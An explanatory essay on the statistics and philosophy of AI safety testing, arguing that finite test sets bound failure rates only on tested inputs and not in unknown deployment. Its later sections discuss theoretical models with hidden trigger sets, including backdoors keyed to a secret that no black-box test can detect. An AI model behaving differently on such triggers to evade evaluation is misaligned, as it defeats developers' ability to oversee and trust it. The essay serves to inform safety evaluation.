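# Why finite safety test sets cannot license failure-rate claims about unknown future usage

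## What a safety test set measures

A safety test set is a finite collection of inputs that a developer or outside evaluator gives an AI model to count how often the model responds unacceptably, for example by explaining how to make a weapon or deleting files the user wanted to keep. Companies run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in documents called system cards. Most readers of a system card want to know how often the model will fail once people use it for purposes nobody listed in advance, but the test measures only how often it fails on the chosen inputs. Estimating the failure rate in real use from the test result requires an assumption about how the test inputs relate to real ones, however many inputs the test includes.

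A test has four parts: the inputs, a model that stays fixed throughout, a grader that labels each response acceptable or unacceptable, and a count of k failures in n trials. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes typical tests. The company ran the final model on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported the share of requests for which the response did not help with the harm. For longer conversations, policy experts specified an imaginary user's persona, goals and tactics, another Claude model played that user, and a grader applied a rubric written for the risk area.

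### Where test inputs come from

People write some test inputs by hand, or write a specification from which a model generates them, as Anthropic's policy experts did. Other inputs are real conversations that the developer chose because they were hard. A developer can also draw conversations at random from past use. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's usual pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial. It proposes adding random sampling, which means taking a random point in a recent conversation, keeping everything up to the user's last message, and having the new model write the next reply.

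Hard inputs reveal failures that ordinary inputs would rarely show. If a model fails once in 100,000 ordinary conversations, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations will show no failure 99% of the time, and the developer learns little about what to fix. A thousand prompts that earlier models failed on may show dozens of failures, but the resulting failure rate describes only those hard prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company built its main benchmark around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

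### Notation

A few symbols keep the different rates apart.

- **x** is an input: everything the model receives before it responds, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, files and tool results.
- **f(x)**, the failure function, is the probability that the fixed model gives an unacceptable response to x.
- **P**, the test distribution, is the probability distribution from which the tester draws inputs, or treats them as drawn.
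- **Q**, the deployment distribution, is the probability distribution of the inputs that the model receives in real use during a stated period.
- **p_P** and **p_Q**, the test failure rate and the deployment failure rate, are the averages of f(x) over P and over Q.

In symbols, with the sums running over all possible inputs:

p_P = Σ P(x) f(x)  and  p_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x).

The system prompt is part of the input x, so published rates for the same model can differ depending on the system prompt. Anthropic, for example, reports one rate for Fable 5.1 with no system prompt and another with the system prompt of its chat product. Both rates are for the same f, measured on different inputs.

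For ordinary software f(x) is either 0 or 1. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. Probability enters because nobody knows which inputs cause failure or when they will occur. A language model adds a second source of chance, since it usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how much the model varies its wording. A single run disagreed with the majority verdict of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study f(x) for individual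 prompts by sampling many responses to each. In their example a model produced no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. A "fixed model" must therefore have fixed settings as well as fixed weights.

P is a real population when a tester samples from a log of conversations, but when experts write 500 prompts, they aren't sampling from anything, and P is a population that the analyst imagines behind the 500. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance across the "broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark". The second quantity corresponds to p_P, and its error bars are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions ended up in the benchmark.

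The failure rate on a test, p_P, can differ greatly from the failure rate in real use, p_Q. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of everyday requests and 2% of hard ones. If a test has equal numbers of each, p_P is about 1%. If one in a thousand real requests is hard, p_Q is about 0.012%, some 84 times lower. This test overstates the failure rate in real use, but it would understate it if it left out a kind of request on which the model often fails.

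### The bound after a test with no failures

Suppose the tester draws n inputs independently from P, runs the model once on each, and sees no failures. The true failure rate p_P could still be above zero. How far above zero could it be?

One trial consists of drawing x from P, getting a response and grading it. The chance of a failure in that trial is f(x) averaged over P, which is p_P by definition. Since the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 - p_P)^n. The larger p_P is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. Let q be the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

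(1 - q)^n = 0.05, and so q = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 - q) = ln 0.05, which is about -3. For small q, ln(1 - q) is close to -q, so q is about 3/n.

This q is an upper confidence bound at the 95% level. If p_P exceeds q, a clean result has less than a 5% chance of occurring. A tester who follows the rule "after n clean trials, declare that p_P is at most q" will therefore be wrong in at most 5% of tests, whatever the value of p_P. The 95% describes the rule over repeated tests, not the probability that this particular model is under the bound, which would require a prior probability for p_P.

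With n = 3,000 the bound is 0.1%, and with n = 30,000 it is 0.01%. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many clean trials. For other confidence levels, the 3 in 3/n becomes ln(1/α), where α is the chance of error the tester will accept. At 99% confidence the constant is 4.6, which is why Bishop and colleagues can say that 4,602 failure-free runs support a failure rate below one in a thousand. Some published bounds use a different constant. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on school mathematics, gives an upper limit of 0.00053% for zero failures in one million trials. This is 5.3/n, the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval.

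*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, credits this result, which doctors call the rule of three, to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use it for series of more than 30 patients. The usual calculation, an average plus or minus two standard errors, doesn't help them because it gives zero plus or minus zero when there are no complications.

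When k is above zero, the bound is higher. It is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still occur with at least 5% probability, which is about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, note that directly measuring a failure rate near one in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of runs. They offer a way to extrapolate the rate from a version of the model that fails more often. Their method needs fewer runs, but it still estimates a failure rate on the inputs they chose.

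### Why the bound holds for every model

The derivation used no facts about f, so it holds even if the model behaves differently on similar inputs, its failures are clustered, or nobody understands how it works. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) states the theorem for all distributions and all classifiers, and the proof is little more than the observation that each independent trial is a biased coin toss.

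Two very different models can have the same p_P. Suppose one fails every time on one input in a thousand (weighted by P) and never on the rest, while the other fails with probability 0.1% on every input. Both have a p_P of 0.1% and a 4.97% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. The bound relies only on the randomness in the tester's draw of inputs and any randomness in the model's outputs. Because the tester controls the draw, the guarantee holds even if the tester knows nothing about the model.

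In Langford's account, the developer must commit to the classifier before seeing the test examples. A developer who looks at the failures, trains the model on those inputs and runs them again will see no failures, but that result does not bound the model's failure rate.

### What the bound needs

The draws from P must be independent, and the grader must catch every failure. A safety standard for industrial software includes both conditions.

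Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the statistical model. Safety tests visibly depart from it, because test writers tend to produce many prompts from one idea. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looked for clusters of similar prompts in several popular benchmarks, using a statistic that is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. Every benchmark scored above 0.6. A near-copy of a prompt that the AI has already passed adds little information, so the number of prompts overstates the amount of evidence.

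Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety tests. It divides the number of prompts, n, by the design effect, 1 + (m - 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If 3,000 prompts from 300 templates, ten per template, produce no failures and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, the effective sample size is about 545, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. This is a rough approximation, because it puts the effective size into the zero-failure formula. Anthropic's newest suite on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. A result with no failures would bound the rate at 1.9% if all 160 conversations were independent, but at 17% if conversations from the same scenario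 always had the same result, because there would then be only 16 independent trials.

The same paper shows that even the unit of counting can be unclear. Anthropic's card for an older model, Claude 2, reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't include enough information to calculate the rate per response. It does mention that on one of the four prompts, the model gave such a response in only about half of its samples.

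Then there is the grader. In a nuclear plant the test engineer knows what each simulated emergency should produce: Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, point out that the reactor should shut down, and anyone can check whether it did. Whether a long answer about drug use crosses a line is a matter of judgement, and in most large tests another language model makes that judgement. If the grader catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share r of acceptable responses, the rate it reports is on average

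r + (s - r) p_P,

a relation that *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses to adjust the pass mark of a test. A grader with no false alarms that misses half of all failures doubles the true bound: 3,000 clean trials then support 0.2% instead of 0.1%. False alarms distort in the other direction. With r = 1%, s = 90% and a true rate of 0.1%, the grader reports about 1.1%, nearly all of it spurious. Anthropic says that it grades harmful requests conservatively on purpose, and that many flagged responses had actively discouraged the user while giving some procedural detail.

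*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the judge's error rates from a set of responses that humans have labelled, then using them to calculate the true failure rate. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, the labelled set contains few of them. That makes s hardest to estimate when the interpretation of a test with no detected failures depends on it most.

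These repairs to the sample size and the grading all improve a statement about p_P, but the decision to release a model depends on p_Q. The derivation never uses Q, and the tester, who controlled the draw from P, cannot control what users will type next month.

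## Why any test result fits any deployment failure rate

A safety test result is compatible with every deployment failure rate from 0 to 100%, however many inputs the test includes. We can prove this with no more mathematics than the rule of three required, by describing a second model that would almost certainly have produced the same results as the tested model, and then a pattern of use in which the second model fails at any rate we choose.

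### The construction

Take any failure function f, any test distribution P, any number of trials n and any target rate r between 0 and 1.

1. Choose a set A of inputs that the test will probably miss. Let η be an upper limit on P(A), the chance that a single test input falls in A.
2. Define a second failure function, f′, that equals f outside A and equals r on every input in A.
3. Let all real use fall in A, so that Q(A) = 1.

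The second model's deployment failure rate is the average of f′ over A, which is r.

We then test both models on the same n inputs. If none of the inputs is in A, the two models have the same failure probability on each one, so any record of passes and failures is as likely from one model as from the other. The chance that at least one of the n inputs is in A is at most nη. So the probability of any test outcome, such as "no failures" or "exactly three failures", differs between the two models by at most nη. If P(A) = 0, the probabilities are identical.

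A suitable A always exists for a language model because the model can receive so many different inputs. Out of N different inputs, at least one must have a test probability of 1/N or less. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 different inputs of just ten tokens, so at least one of those has a test probability of 10^-50 or less. If the test is a fixed list of 500 prompts, every prompt off the list has a test probability of zero.

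Suppose the first model never fails, n is 3,000, η is one in a billion and r is 50%. The first model is certain to pass every trial, and the second has at least a 99.9997% chance of doing so. When either model passes them all, the tester reports that p_P is at most 0.1%. This is true of both models, since the second model's p_P is at most one in two billion, even though that model's p_Q is 50%.

A rule that turns test data into an upper bound on p_Q and is correct in 95% of tests for every f and every Q can't be useful for any of them. If r is 1, the second model always fails in use, so the rule must give it a bound of 100% in at least 95% of tests. The first model's test data are almost indistinguishable from the second's, so the rule must also give the first model a bound of 100% in at least 95% of tests, less nη, even if that model never fails.

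Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a related result about estimating a mean. As Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, their theorem implies that no finite sample gives a nontrivial upper confidence bound on the mean of a non-negative quantity without further restrictions. An enormous value with a minute probability can raise the mean by any amount and still almost never appear in the sample. A failure counts as at most 1 toward p_P, so rare failures can't raise p_P by much, which is why the test can bound it. An estimate of p_Q instead weights each test input x by its likelihood ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more probable x is in deployment than in the test. This ratio has no upper limit, so failures that are rare in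 the test can raise p_Q substantially.

### When the model is fixed and usage is free

The construction changes both the model and the usage, but after release the weights are usually fixed and only people's use of the model varies. Since p_Q is a weighted average of f, it can take any value between the lowest and highest values of f, but none outside that range. If usage is split between an input on which the model never fails and one on which it always fails, p_Q equals the share of use that goes to the failing input. A single reliably failing input therefore allows a failure rate near 1, even if the developer knows all about that input.

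The system prompt is part of every input, so one edit to it changes all inputs at once, even if users send varied prompts and keep writing exactly what they wrote the week before. On July 8, 2025, xAI noticed undesired replies from its Grok bot. In an explanation quoted in Willison (2025), the company traced them to a few lines in the bot's instructions, one of which described it as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct.

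*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents in deployment without accounting for what users will send. It runs each model 100 times on each of 90 prompts, then multiplies the average failure rate by the number of queries expected in deployment. It describes this method as "direct estimation of operational risk under realistic deployment conditions". The repeated runs give a good estimate of f on those 90 prompts, but the multiplication assumes that the average failure rate over everything users send will equal the average over the 90. One model, Gemma, failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses, which the paper's broader definitions count as failures. At a million queries, that gives 141,400 incidents. If only one real query in a thousand resembles the test prompts and the model never fails on the rest, the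 number is about 141.

### When usage is fixed and the model is unknown

Suppose instead that the developer knows exactly how people will use the model. If Q equals P, then p_Q equals p_P and the test's bound carries over. If they differ, uncertainty about f on a set A can change p_Q by at most Q(A), the share of use that falls in A. A large gap between test and deployment therefore requires a set with a lot of weight under Q and very little under P.

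For example, suppose a test is entirely in English, 3% of real requests are in Welsh, and the rest are in English and resemble the test prompts. After 3,000 clean trials, the ordinary bound covers the English requests, but the model might fail on every Welsh one. The upper limit on p_Q is then about 3.1%, which is much lower than 100%, but calculating it requires knowing Q.

More test data would not reduce the 3%. Suppose someone knows the labelled test distribution perfectly and also knows the distribution of deployment inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if a further assumption determines how the correct labels there depend on the inputs. In the paper's setting, the correct label for a given input may change between test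 and use. Here f stays the same, so after unlimited testing only the inputs that P never produces remain uncertain.

Even when Q equals P, the bound applies to an average over all use, and a particular user may care about one input. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at the next individual input, assuming only that no exact input ever recurs. The average width of such an interval has a lower limit that doesn't fall as n grows. For a model that fails with probability 0.1% on every input, Barber's formula gives a 95% interval at least one percentage point wide on average, ten times the failure rate. When inputs never recur, the data from this model look just like those from a model that always fails on a random one in a thousand inputs. A tester can tell the two apart at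 a given prompt by running it many times, but those runs don't distinguish them at other prompts.

### What a found failure proves

The construction also works in reverse. Suppose a model fails 40 of 1,000 trials. If r is 0, so that the altered model never fails on A, and all use falls in A, the test still produces about 40 failures but p_Q is zero. Observed failures therefore give no positive lower bound on the deployment failure rate, just as clean trials give no upper bound below 100%.

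Even a proof that a system makes infinitely many errors doesn't determine its failure rate in deployment. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on the theoretical limits of policing what language models output, includes such a proof and points out that it gives no positive lower bound on average error under an arbitrary distribution. The proof also doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed.

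A correctly graded failure permanently proves that f(x) is above zero for that x in the fixed model, but no number of passes proves that f(x) is zero for every x. Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test could miss whole classes of critical cases.

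In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, which covers tests where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) made this more precise by separating obligations, which require a system to show some behaviour, from prohibitions, which forbid one. "The model can write a sonnet" is an obligation, and one sonnet verifies it. "The model never deletes files that the user wanted to keep" is a prohibition, which one such deletion refutes but black-box tests can never verify.

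The proof doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. A system that can respond differently to the same input may still have unseen behaviours after a tester has tried every input. If Dijkstra's multiplier always gives the same answer to the same input, 2^54 tests would settle whether it is correct. But a language model that picks its words at random could respond safely to every possible input once and still respond unsafely when one of them is repeated.

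The difference matters when a developer knows a little about usage. Suppose logs show that a certain prompt makes up one in 10,000 real requests, and the model fails on it half the time. Then p_Q is at least 0.005%, however the model behaves on other prompts. If the model never fails on that prompt, the developer can conclude only that p_Q is at most 99.99%.

### How wrong an estimate must be when inputs are random

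The construction shows that different deployment failure rates fit the same data, but not how wrong an estimate of p_Q must be. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates a minimum error for a model with a trigger set, a set of inputs on which it behaves differently from a safe model. The trigger need not be deliberate. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

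For a passive tester, who draws inputs at random from P, the theorem states that the worst-case expected error of any estimate of p_Q is at least

(δL/4)(1 - ε)^m.

Here m is the number of test inputs, written n above. The probability that a test input falls in the trigger set is at most ε, and the probability that a deployment input does is at least δ. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and an acceptable response as 0, L is the difference between the two failure rates. The expected error is the average distance between the estimate and the true rate, and "worst-case" refers to whichever of two models makes that average larger.

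The two models are a safe one and an unsafe one that respond identically outside the trigger set. The proof has four steps.

1. On one random test input, the models can behave differently only if the input is in the trigger set, which has a probability of at most ε.
2. Over m independent inputs, the probability that the test misses the trigger set every time is at least (1 - ε)^m. In that case both models produce the same data.
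3. In deployment, their failure rates differ by at least δL.
4. Choose one of the models by tossing a coin, and ask the tester to estimate its deployment failure rate from the data. The tester will be closer to the wrong model's rate with a probability of at least (1 - ε)^m/2, because identical data leave only a guess. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half the gap, or δL/2. Multiplying the two gives the bound. The worse of the two cases can't be better than their average, so the bound holds for the worst case too.

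Suppose the trigger set makes up 0.001% of test inputs and half of real use, and the unsafe model always fails on it and never elsewhere. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. With m = 10,000, the test has a 90% chance of missing the trigger set, and the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. Any estimation method will therefore be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. Step 4 can be tightened to double the bound to about 0.23, because the distances from any estimate to the two failure rates add up to at least the gap between them.

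For a fixed ε, more testing helps. A random test needs 100,000 inputs on average to hit this trigger set once and, by the rule of three, about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of doing so. But the tester doesn't know ε. After 300,000 clean trials, ε could still be one in ten million, and δ could still be 0.5. If the test does hit the trigger set, the tester learns that the model is unsafe, but needs information about Q to work out how often it will fail in use.

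### When testers choose their inputs

Red-teamers, the people who try to make a model misbehave before release, don't draw inputs at random. They try something, look at the response and decide what to try next. Srivastava's second theorem applies to such adaptive testers, who may choose any input at all in the light of every earlier response. The worst-case expected error is then at least

(εL/4)(1 - mε).

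With the same numbers this comes to 0.00000225, some 50,000 times smaller than the passive bound.

An adaptive tester could find a trigger set with a recognisable theme, such as snow, so Srivastava scatters the trigger set using a hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The trigger inputs are those with a number below ε. The numbers for any m inputs are independent, so the responses to earlier inputs don't help the tester choose the next one. Each new input hits the trigger set with probability ε, however the tester picks it, and the chance of at least one hit in m attempts is at most mε.

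Scattering the trigger set also limits how often users reach it. A randomly chosen share ε of all possible inputs receives, on average, a share ε of the use, whatever people use the model for. The deployment failure rates of the safe and unsafe models therefore differ by only εL on average, compared with δL in the passive theorem.

In this argument, Q is fixed before the trigger set is chosen at random. If Q can depend on the trigger set, as it does in the construction, the large gap returns even for adaptive testers. But users must then somehow reach inputs that a skilled tester could not find. This could happen by coincidence, though that is unlikely, or someone with inside knowledge could cause it. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a party with a secret key could trigger unsafe behaviour in a model that no feasible black-box test could distinguish from a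 safe one.

For ordinary failures, the comparison favours red-teaming. Snow and abusive language (another of Srivastava's examples) are rare in some tests but common for some users, and a person can think of both. Neither theorem measures how often testers anticipate what users will do.

### How plausible the hidden failures are

These are worst-case results, and Srivastava says explicitly that they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The results also assume that the unsafe model behaves perfectly outside its trigger set. A real model that fails badly on some inputs may fail occasionally on similar ones, which would give a tester some warning. Both theorems concern testers who see only the model's responses and cannot inspect its internals.

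How much the worst case matters depends on how likely it was before the test. Suppose a developer gives a 1% probability to the unsafe model in the example and 99% to the safe one. An estimated failure rate of zero is then off by half a percentage point on average, far less than 11. But by Bayes' rule, 10,000 clean trials only reduce the probability of the unsafe model from 1% to 0.91%, so the developer's confidence rests almost entirely on whatever justified the 1%.

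Assuming that a model is simple doesn't rule out hidden failures, at least for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show this in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* with a circuit that treats its input as a number and fails whenever that number lies between two limits. This takes just two comparisons, so a small circuit can do it. With 100-bit inputs, a tester who makes a trillion adaptively chosen queries cannot reliably distinguish a circuit that never fails from one that fails on 300 quadrillion inputs. Those inputs are fewer than one in a trillion of all possible inputs, so the failures would matter only if real use were concentrated on them. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove any.

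They also give an example in which a few tests are enough. A parity function checks whether an odd number of the bits in a chosen set are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that the system computes some parity function, an incorrect one therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. The 20 tests justify a conclusion about every possible input because the tester knows how the system's behaviour on one input relates to its behaviour on the rest.

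Nobody has knowledge that strong about a language model, but weaker assumptions can also give a bound. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) proposes one based on simplicity. Sometimes every reasonably simple account of the correct labels that fits the test data implies that a classifier will do well on new inputs. In that case, according to the paper, it is more likely that the classifier will do well than that the truth is very complicated. The paper also notes that its formal assumption is equivalent to the resulting bound, apart from sampling error. People rely on simplicity in much the same way whenever they generalise from past cases to new ones, so the construction can look like ordinary scepticism about induction.

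## How the argument relates to the problem of induction

No finite set of observations entails anything about unobserved cases. If the construction rests only on that, it seems to prove too much, because it would equally undermine the belief that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing. This objection is partly right, since a hidden exception is logically possible in both cases. But a random sample limits how common hidden failures can be only among the population of inputs it was drawn from. Someone who accepts ordinary inductive reasoning can therefore still ask for further justification before accepting a claim about deployment.

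### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what justifies the step from "bread like this has always nourished me" to "this bread will nourish me". The step seems to need a premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers call the uniformity principle. Hume argued that pure logic can't support this principle, because it "implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". He argued that experience can't support it either, because inferring that the principle will keep holding from the fact that it has held so far already assumes the principle. Even so, Hume didn't doubt that people should rely on experience.

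Black-box testers are in much the same position as Hume's eater of bread. They see a prompt and a response, but not what Hume called the "secret powers" that connect them. Hume also noticed that people don't trust every resemblance. Nothing looks more alike than eggs, he wrote, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Two prompts can look just as similar to a tester and still get very different responses.

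Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about the color of every other emerald. Assuming that nature is uniform doesn't settle which hypothesis to accept, because both describe a uniform pattern.

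We could call a model "testsafe" if it responds acceptably to the kinds of input that were tested and unacceptably to all others. Every test a model passes is equally consistent with the model being safe and with it being testsafe. Grue emeralds seem implausible because we know of nothing that would make an emerald's colour depend on when someone looks at it. It is more plausible that a model behaves somewhat worse on kinds of input nobody tested, because developers often train a model on the same kinds of harmful request that they test, so its behaviour may well depend on what the testers thought of.

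### What random sampling adds

Suppose a developer has a log of a million conversations, picks 3,000 with a random number generator, and sees no failures when the model replies to them. The model might still have a failure pattern as odd as Goodman's, such as always failing when the number of characters in the conversation is prime. If such conversations make up 0.1% of the log, the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one. This is true even if the developer never thought of prime numbers, and it doesn't depend on assuming that the other 997,000 conversations resemble the 3,000.

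Some philosophers think this kind of reasoning solves Hume's problem. In *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, Campbell and Franklin trace the idea to Bernoulli in 1713 and its modern form to Donald Williams and David Stove. They call it "undoubtedly true" but acknowledge that it has not won wide acceptance. It is an attempt to avoid the first half of Hume's argument. As Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume showed that logic can't prove that the next loaf of bread will nourish, which leaves open whether logic could prove that it very probably will.

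But nobody has a random sample of all bread, past and future. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, objects that Stove's sampling proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness. Indurkhya also argues that a sample taken from only part of a population's range is open to a generalised grue paradox, however large the sample is.

A developer can make the randomness assumption true for a log of past conversations by sampling from it at random. A thorough sceptic might doubt the random number generator, but anyone who trusts a shuffled pack of cards has no special reason to. Next month's conversations had no chance of entering the sample, so for them the developer faces Goodman's puzzle. The sample fits the hypothesis that the failure rate will stay the same, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that the rate will change after the log ends.

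Cameron argues in *Randomness and Mr. Goodman's Paradox* that grue poses no paradox, because sound inductions need unbiased samples and any sample we could encounter would be biased with respect to grue. That may be a good reason not to predict that later emeralds will be blue. It doesn't show that they will be green, because the emeralds examined so far include no later ones, whichever word we use for their colour.

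The bound for the log is sampling-based, meaning that it depends on how the developer picked the inputs. Any bound for next month is model-based, where "model" means a statistical assumption about how failures or usage vary, not the AI. The assumption could be about Q, for instance that next month's conversations come from the same distribution as the log, or about f, for instance that the AI fails at most twice as often in Welsh as in English. In the earlier example, where the 3% of requests in Welsh went untested, this assumption about f lowers the upper limit from 3.1% to 0.103%. The test results are the same, so the whole improvement comes from the assumption.

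### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

Machine learning has its own version of Hume's problem. A learning algorithm uses labeled examples to predict the labels of other inputs. The target function is the true rule that gives each input its label. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, the first does better than the second on "as many" target functions as it does worse.

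Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the result with bowls of oatmeal, and their example carries over to prompts. Suppose there are eight possible prompts, a model always responds to each in the same way, and it has passed the six that a tester tried. The model could behave in four ways on the remaining two: pass both, pass only the first, pass only the second, or fail both. A prediction of two passes is entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. The same holds for any other prediction, so each gets one of the two prompts wrong on average across the four cases.

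Averaging over all target functions gives each of these possibilities equal weight, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each untried prompt to decide whether the model fails on it. The coins are independent, so the six passes carry no information about the other two prompts.

This result is consistent with the usual bound from random sampling, which is 0.1% after 3,000 passes. If coin tosses decided f, the next new prompt from P would still have a 50% chance of failure after the model had passed 3,000 different prompts. But the model would fail on about half of all prompts, so it would have only one chance in 2^3000 of passing that many. A tester who declared a 0.1% bound after a clean test would be wrong, but clean tests would almost never happen.

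Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects that such guarantees are "backwards". They fix the target function, which nobody knows, and average over possible data sets, even though the tester already has a particular one. The objection also applies to the 95% bound, and answering it requires a prior.

#### Why weight all possibilities equally?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They cite George Boole, who pointed out in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, we can learn nothing about the remaining balls from those already drawn. Wolpert's 1996 paper put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a learning algorithm to show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert first has to justify the uniform distribution,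 and also the assumption that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution at all. In the 2020 chapter, Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions and denies advocating it.

In a reply to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, Wolpert distinguishes two uniform priors, one over patterns of bits and the other over their frequencies. If every sequence of passes and failures is equally likely, the chance of failure on the next trial is still 50% after 3,000 passes. That chance falls to one in 3,002 if every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely instead. The second prior allows learning because it assumes that a single unknown rate governs all the trials, including future ones.

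Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker result that doesn't average over possibilities. In standard learning problems, any algorithm that uses only data will do badly in some situation where another algorithm would do well. The construction in the previous section doesn't use an average either, so rejecting the uniform average doesn't refute it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend standard methods that Wolpert's theorem appears to put on a par with absurd ones. Suppose a developer tests two candidate models on 3,000 random inputs and releases the one with fewer failures. By Wolpert's count, releasing the one with more failures would do better just as often outside the test set. But they derive a bound, √(ln 2/6,000), which implies that the released model's expected failure rate is at most 1.1 percentage points above that of the better model, whatever the two models are. Releasing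 the model with more failures would instead guarantee an expected failure rate within 1.1 points of the worse model's. Both guarantees require independent draws from one distribution, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that such results extend little beyond that condition. If P and Q differ, the model with fewer test failures may fail more often in use.

### Whether a prior can supply the missing link

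A Bayesian developer assigns prior probabilities to the possible failure functions before the test and updates them by Bayes' rule afterwards. Bayesian methods need a prior to produce an answer, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat it as an input alongside the data. The prior covers both tested and untested inputs, so it might seem to provide the connection between them that the test lacks.

Suppose 20% of deployment lies in a region that the test doesn't cover, such as long sessions in which the model operates other software. The developer gives a 5% probability to a fault that makes the model fail half the time there, and a 95% probability to its never failing there. The expected rate of failures from that region, as a share of all use, is

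0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The model then passes every test on inputs from the other 80%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fault becomes

0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95b),

where a is the probability of a clean test if the fault exists and b is the probability if it doesn't. If the prior treats the two regions as independent, a equals b, they cancel, and the probability is still 5%. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on what the tested region adds to the overall failure rate is 0.08%. After three million it is 0.00008%. The expected failures from the untested region stay at 0.5% throughout. That figure is an average of two very different outcomes: a 95% chance that the region adds nothing and a 5% chance that it adds ten percentage points.

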